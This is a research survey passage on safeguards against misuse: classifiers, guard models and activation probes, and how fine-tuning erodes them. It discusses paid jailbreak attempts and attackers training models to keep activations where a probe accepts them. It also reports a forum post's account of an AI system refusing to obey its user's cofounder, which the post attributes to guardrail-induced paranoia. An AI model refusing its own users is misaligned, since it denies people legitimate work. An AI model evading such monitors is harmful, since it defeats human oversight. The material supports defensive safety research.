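The strongest results for outside checks come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe checks the model's activations during every conversation and sends suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier. The classifier evaluates the response together with the prompt, which makes disguised answers easier to spot. The system then combines the probe's and classifier's scores to make the final decision.

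In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic also paid people to attack it, and they found one serious vulnerability in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. A vulnerability counted as serious if an attack got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No attack got that much detail on all eight questions.

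The previous system had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have found three or four, so finding only one is encouraging but could be partly luck. Experts working outside the paid programme also broke an intermediate version on all the target questions, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

All of these attacks used prompts, so the results don't directly measure resistance to fine-tuning. The separate classifier should work as before on a fine-tuned model if the model's responses look similar. The probe is less certain to work, because it reads activations that fine-tuning can change. The system also covers only one group of dangers. If fine-tuning made a model lie to its users or give bad medical advice, a weapons filter would let those responses through.

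### A guard model can be fine-tuned too

Many filters are language models, known as guard models, which a company may want to fine-tune for its own field. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *TamperBench*, fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca and gave them 20 harmful prompts before and after. IBM's Granite Guardian refused 85% of the prompts before fine-tuning and none afterward. WildGuard's refusal rate fell from 35% to 5%. Llama Guard 3 lost part of its internal separation between harmful and harmless prompts.

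The team suggests that guard models are especially brittle because they concentrate what they have learned about safety in a few directions in their activations, but the evidence is thin. The test used 20 prompts, so WildGuard's decline amounts to six answers. The team also counted refusals by keyword, which is a crude way to test a model whose job is to output a label. After fine-tuning, all of Granite Guardian's answers were ambiguous, neither refusing nor giving harmful content. How dangerous that is depends on the system around it. A system that blocks anything the guard hasn't clearly approved would become useless, while one that blocks only what the guard has flagged would let harmful requests through.

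A penalty that kept the important activations close to their original values during fine-tuning brought Granite Guardian back to 75%. Not fine-tuning the guard model would avoid the problem entirely.

### Any-Depth Alignment

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tried to use what a chat model already represents about harm. Chat models are trained with a marker that shows where the assistant's turn begins, and they learn to refuse at that point. The researchers insert the marker again partway through a response and apply a linear classifier to the model's activations there to detect whether the response so far is harmful. If it is, the system stops the response.

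Across model families and sizes, the classifier was more than 99.5% accurate on held-out examples when it read the marker, and clearly less accurate when it read the latest word of the response. The check takes about as long as generating one more token.

They tested the probe by supplying the opening of a harmful response, up to 2,500 tokens long, and counting how often each defence stopped it. When given the first 500 tokens of answers to AdvBench requests, Gemma-2-9B on its own stopped 0.4% of the time. A version with Qi and colleagues' recovery training stopped 58% of the time. Llama Guard 4, a separate guard model, caught 95%, and the probe caught 100%.

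They then fine-tuned the models with LoRA and repeated the test. With 100 tokens supplied, the refusal rate of the version with recovery training fell from 90% to 10% after 50 steps on harmless Alpaca data. The probe still stopped more than 99% of responses after 1,000 steps. After fine-tuning on harmful data, it stopped about 90% for Gemma 2 and about 100% for Llama 2. The probe's figures count responses that it cut off, so they don't show that the models themselves had started refusing again.

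This is good evidence that a probe can outlast the behaviour of the model it reads, with some reservations. According to the paper's appendix, a jailbroken GPT model generated both the harmful texts used to train the probe and the openings used in the test, so the probe may have learned to recognise that model's style as well as harm. Tests with automated prompt attacks avoid this problem, but their results after fine-tuning were more mixed. Before fine-tuning, one of these attacks got past Gemma 2's probe 2% of the time. After 200 steps on harmless data, it succeeded 42% of the time, or 28% when the researchers switched off the LoRA correction while reading the marker. For Llama 2, the rate rose only from 2% to 4%. It isn't clear why harmless data weakened Gemma 2's probe so much more than Llama 2's.

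None of the fine-tuning was designed to fool the probe either. An attacker who knew about the probe might train a model to give harmful answers while keeping its activations in the range the probe accepts. A company could make this harder by keeping the probe secret and inspecting the training data, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no such defence can guarantee safety when the user controls the weights.

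### Can a model still recognise harm after it stops refusing?

A probe can survive fine-tuning if the model represents harm separately from its decision to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this by comparing activations at two places in the input. At the last word of the user's request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even if the model went on to comply. At the end of the prompt, after the markers that follow the request, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

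Zhao and colleagues tested whether these patterns affect behaviour by appending a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the activations in the "harmful" direction changed the model's answer to yes, but pushing them in the "refusal" direction generally left it at no, even though the same push could make the model refuse harmless requests. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. This fits the earlier routing explanation, in which a fine-tuned model still detects harm but no longer acts on that signal.

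How much survives may depend on the attack. Kabir and Tiganj made models harmful either with SFT on harmful answers or with reinforcement learning, and then asked them to judge the requests they had been answering. The models trained with reinforcement learning still rated them as clear violations that a safe assistant should refuse. The SFT models largely lost this ability. The researchers also tried telling the models to think about safety before answering:

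| | Harmfulness, plain request | Harmfulness, told to consider safety |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, reinforcement learning | 4.99 | 1.53 |
| Llama 3.1, reinforcement learning | 4.98 | 2.56 |
| Qwen2.5, SFT | 4.54 | 4.29 |
| Llama 3.1, SFT | 4.83 | 4.78 |

Two differences may explain why Kabir and Tiganj's SFT results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose probe still worked after SFT on harmful data. Kabir and Tiganj's SFT was much more destructive, cutting Llama 3.1's score on school mathematics from 84.6% to 0.7%, while reinforcement learning left it at 81.5%. A model this damaged may fail a question about safety policy because it has lost general ability. Kabir and Tiganj also tested the model by asking it questions, whereas the probe read activations, which may hold information that no longer reaches a model's answers.

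A company that sells fine-tuning would be wise to retest any probe on each customer's model. It could also have the original model check the fine-tuned model's responses. That would cost more, but fine-tuning couldn't affect the check.

A model that still represents requests as harmful after fine-tuning, but answers them anyway, is just as useful to an attacker as one that doesn't, and perhaps more so if its other abilities are intact. This knowledge protects people only when something outside the model reads it and acts on it.

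### When one layer fails

A simple calculation shows how a filter and a model's own refusals work together. Let $c$ be the share of harmful requests that the model complies with, and $q$ the share of the resulting harmful responses that the filter stops. The share that gets through is

$$L=c\,(1-q).$$

Here is an invented example, in which fine-tuning raises the model's compliance from 2% to 90%:

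| | Model complies | Filter stops | Gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2% | 95% | 0.1% |
| After, filter unaffected | 90% | 95% | 4.5% |
| After, filter weakened too | 90% | 50% | 45% |

Even when the filter is unaffected, 45 times as many harmful responses get through, the same proportional rise as without a filter. The filter would have to stop about 99.9% of harmful responses to keep the rate at 0.1%. Trained refusals therefore still matter when a good filter is in place.

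The filter can also alert the company, a benefit the table leaves out. In the middle row, someone who sends 20 harmful requests gets about one harmful answer on average and sets off the filter about 17 times. A company that watches for this can close the account long before the attacker gets everything they want. Trained refusals don't raise an alarm by themselves, and a model that has lost them produces no refusals for the company to monitor.

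The last row shows the case where both layers weaken together. The central point of *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) is that layers of protection help only to the extent that they fail under different conditions. Suppose a model complies with 90% of harmful requests and a company runs two filters that each miss 5% of the harmful responses. If their misses are independent, about 0.2% of harmful requests get an answer past both filters. If both miss the same responses, the second filter adds nothing and the figure is 4.5%.

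Cunningham and colleagues found some of this independence in practice. On their collection of jailbreak attempts, the scores from the probe and the separate classifier were less correlated than the scores from two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier worked best. But fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals could also shift the activations the probe relies on, a weakness that a separate classifier doesn't share.

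Refusal rules for different subjects, such as fraud and weapons, don't work well as separate layers of defense either, because training that breaks one can break the others. Kabir and Tiganj used reinforcement learning to make models comply with eight harmful requests from a single category. In most cases the models then complied across all 16 categories tested, with an average harmfulness of about 4.6 out of 5.

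### Gradual, sudden and correlated decline

Adding doses to the calculation gives the shapes of decline to expect. In this invented example, compliance rises from 2% towards 90% and is halfway there at 20 harmful examples. The Hill slope is 1 for the gradual decline and 4 for the sudden one. The figures are the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer:

| Harmful examples | Gradual, no filter | Sudden, no filter | Gradual, separate filter | Gradual, filter weakens too |
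|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 20% | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| 20 | 46% | 46% | 2% | 13% |
| 80 | 72% | 90% | 4% | 30% |
| 320 | 85% | 90% | 4% | 40% |

The separate filter stops 95% of harmful responses at every dose. The filter in the last column fails along with the model, and its catch rate falls from 95% towards 50% along the same curve as the model's refusals. The two filtered systems are equally safe at the start, but at the highest dose the one with correlated failures lets through about ten times as many harmful responses.

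Trained refusals seem prone to sudden decline, since they often depend on the first few words of a response. Llama 3 8B Instruct went from nearly intact to almost fully broken between the two lowest doses in the series described earlier. Trained character might decline more gradually, because it affects many kinds of behaviour and an attack on one may leave the others in place. This is mostly a guess, as OpenAI's trait results cover only one dose. A filter or monitor is most likely to decline along with the main model if it is a guard model that a company fine-tunes on the same data, or a probe that nobody retests.

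None of these curves can show the effect of removing a separate filter. The filter's catch rate stays the same however much the model is fine-tuned, then drops to zero when someone runs the model without it. An IC50 measured in harmful examples would make the filter look infinitely robust, which would dangerously mislead anyone planning to release the weights.

### Trust, control and the cost of firm guardrails

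The best argument for outside checks is that they don't depend on the training having worked. A classifier can block instructions for making a weapon whether the model wrote them because of a jailbreak, a customer's fine-tuning or a flaw nobody noticed. Developers can also update the classifier without retraining the model. Both advantages matter a lot to a company that runs its own models.

Trust-based methods look better where no filter is running or where nobody anticipated the harm. An agent working for hours on someone's files can do damage that a weapons classifier would not recognise, and it would help if the agent were disposed to avoid damage. A model's character is also one of the few safeguards that can remain after someone downloads the weights, although a determined attacker can train it away.

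A more radical argument is that strict control makes models less trustworthy. *Further Meditations on the "Sorry Dave-idad, I'm afraid I can't do that" Incident* (simeon_c, November 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that misuse guardrails caused an incident in which an AI system in effect refused to obey the writer's cofounder. Today's models have to resist manipulation far more persistent and sophisticated than any person could withstand. The post argues that training this resistance into a model produces something like paranoia about forbidden subjects, which spreads to anything that resembles them. The model may then act against its own user when a conversation comes near those subjects.

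The post recommends removing most safeguards against cyberattacks, including filters that shut an agent down. It accepts that this would give unskilled attackers more access to offensive tools, but argues that skilled attackers already get around the safeguards and that law-abiding companies would gain better defences. For biological weapons, it recommends keeping the outside classifiers and removing the trained refusals.

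The mechanism is possible, because if training examples shape the character a model plays, thousands of examples of suspicion could produce a suspicious character. But the post infers a cause from one incident, without comparing the system with a similar one that lacked the guardrails. It acknowledges that the question needs experiments and proposes a good one. A model would get prompts increasingly close to cybersecurity, starting with plainly unrelated ones, to test whether misaligned behaviour rises. A rise would support the argument, but the experiment would also need a model with weaker guardrails for comparison, since security work might bring out bad behaviour for other reasons.

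Removing refusals also has risks. In the experiments with "helpful-only" models described earlier, training models to comply with everything caused some emergent misalignment, the kind of problem simeon_c hopes to reduce. Adding character training reduced the misalignment, so a developer who followed simeon_c's advice would probably need to replace the refusals with something else.

The post also suggests that removing the trained safeguards would be an easy decision if more than half of serious cyberattacks already use closed models. That doesn't follow, because the share of successful attacks that used closed models doesn't measure how many attacks the safeguards prevented. Closed models could account for more than half of successful attacks even if their safeguards had stopped nine out of ten attempts.

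The argument is weaker against outside filters than against trained refusals, as simeon_c partly concedes. A filter added after training doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't instil paranoia in the way that training might. According to the post, an agent might still react to the prospect of a filter ending its run. The agent would need to know about the filter from its training or its task, and a developer can test for such a reaction by running the same agent with and without that information. If firm refusals do distort a model's character, that would be a reason to move more of the control outside the model, at least for companies that keep the weights private.
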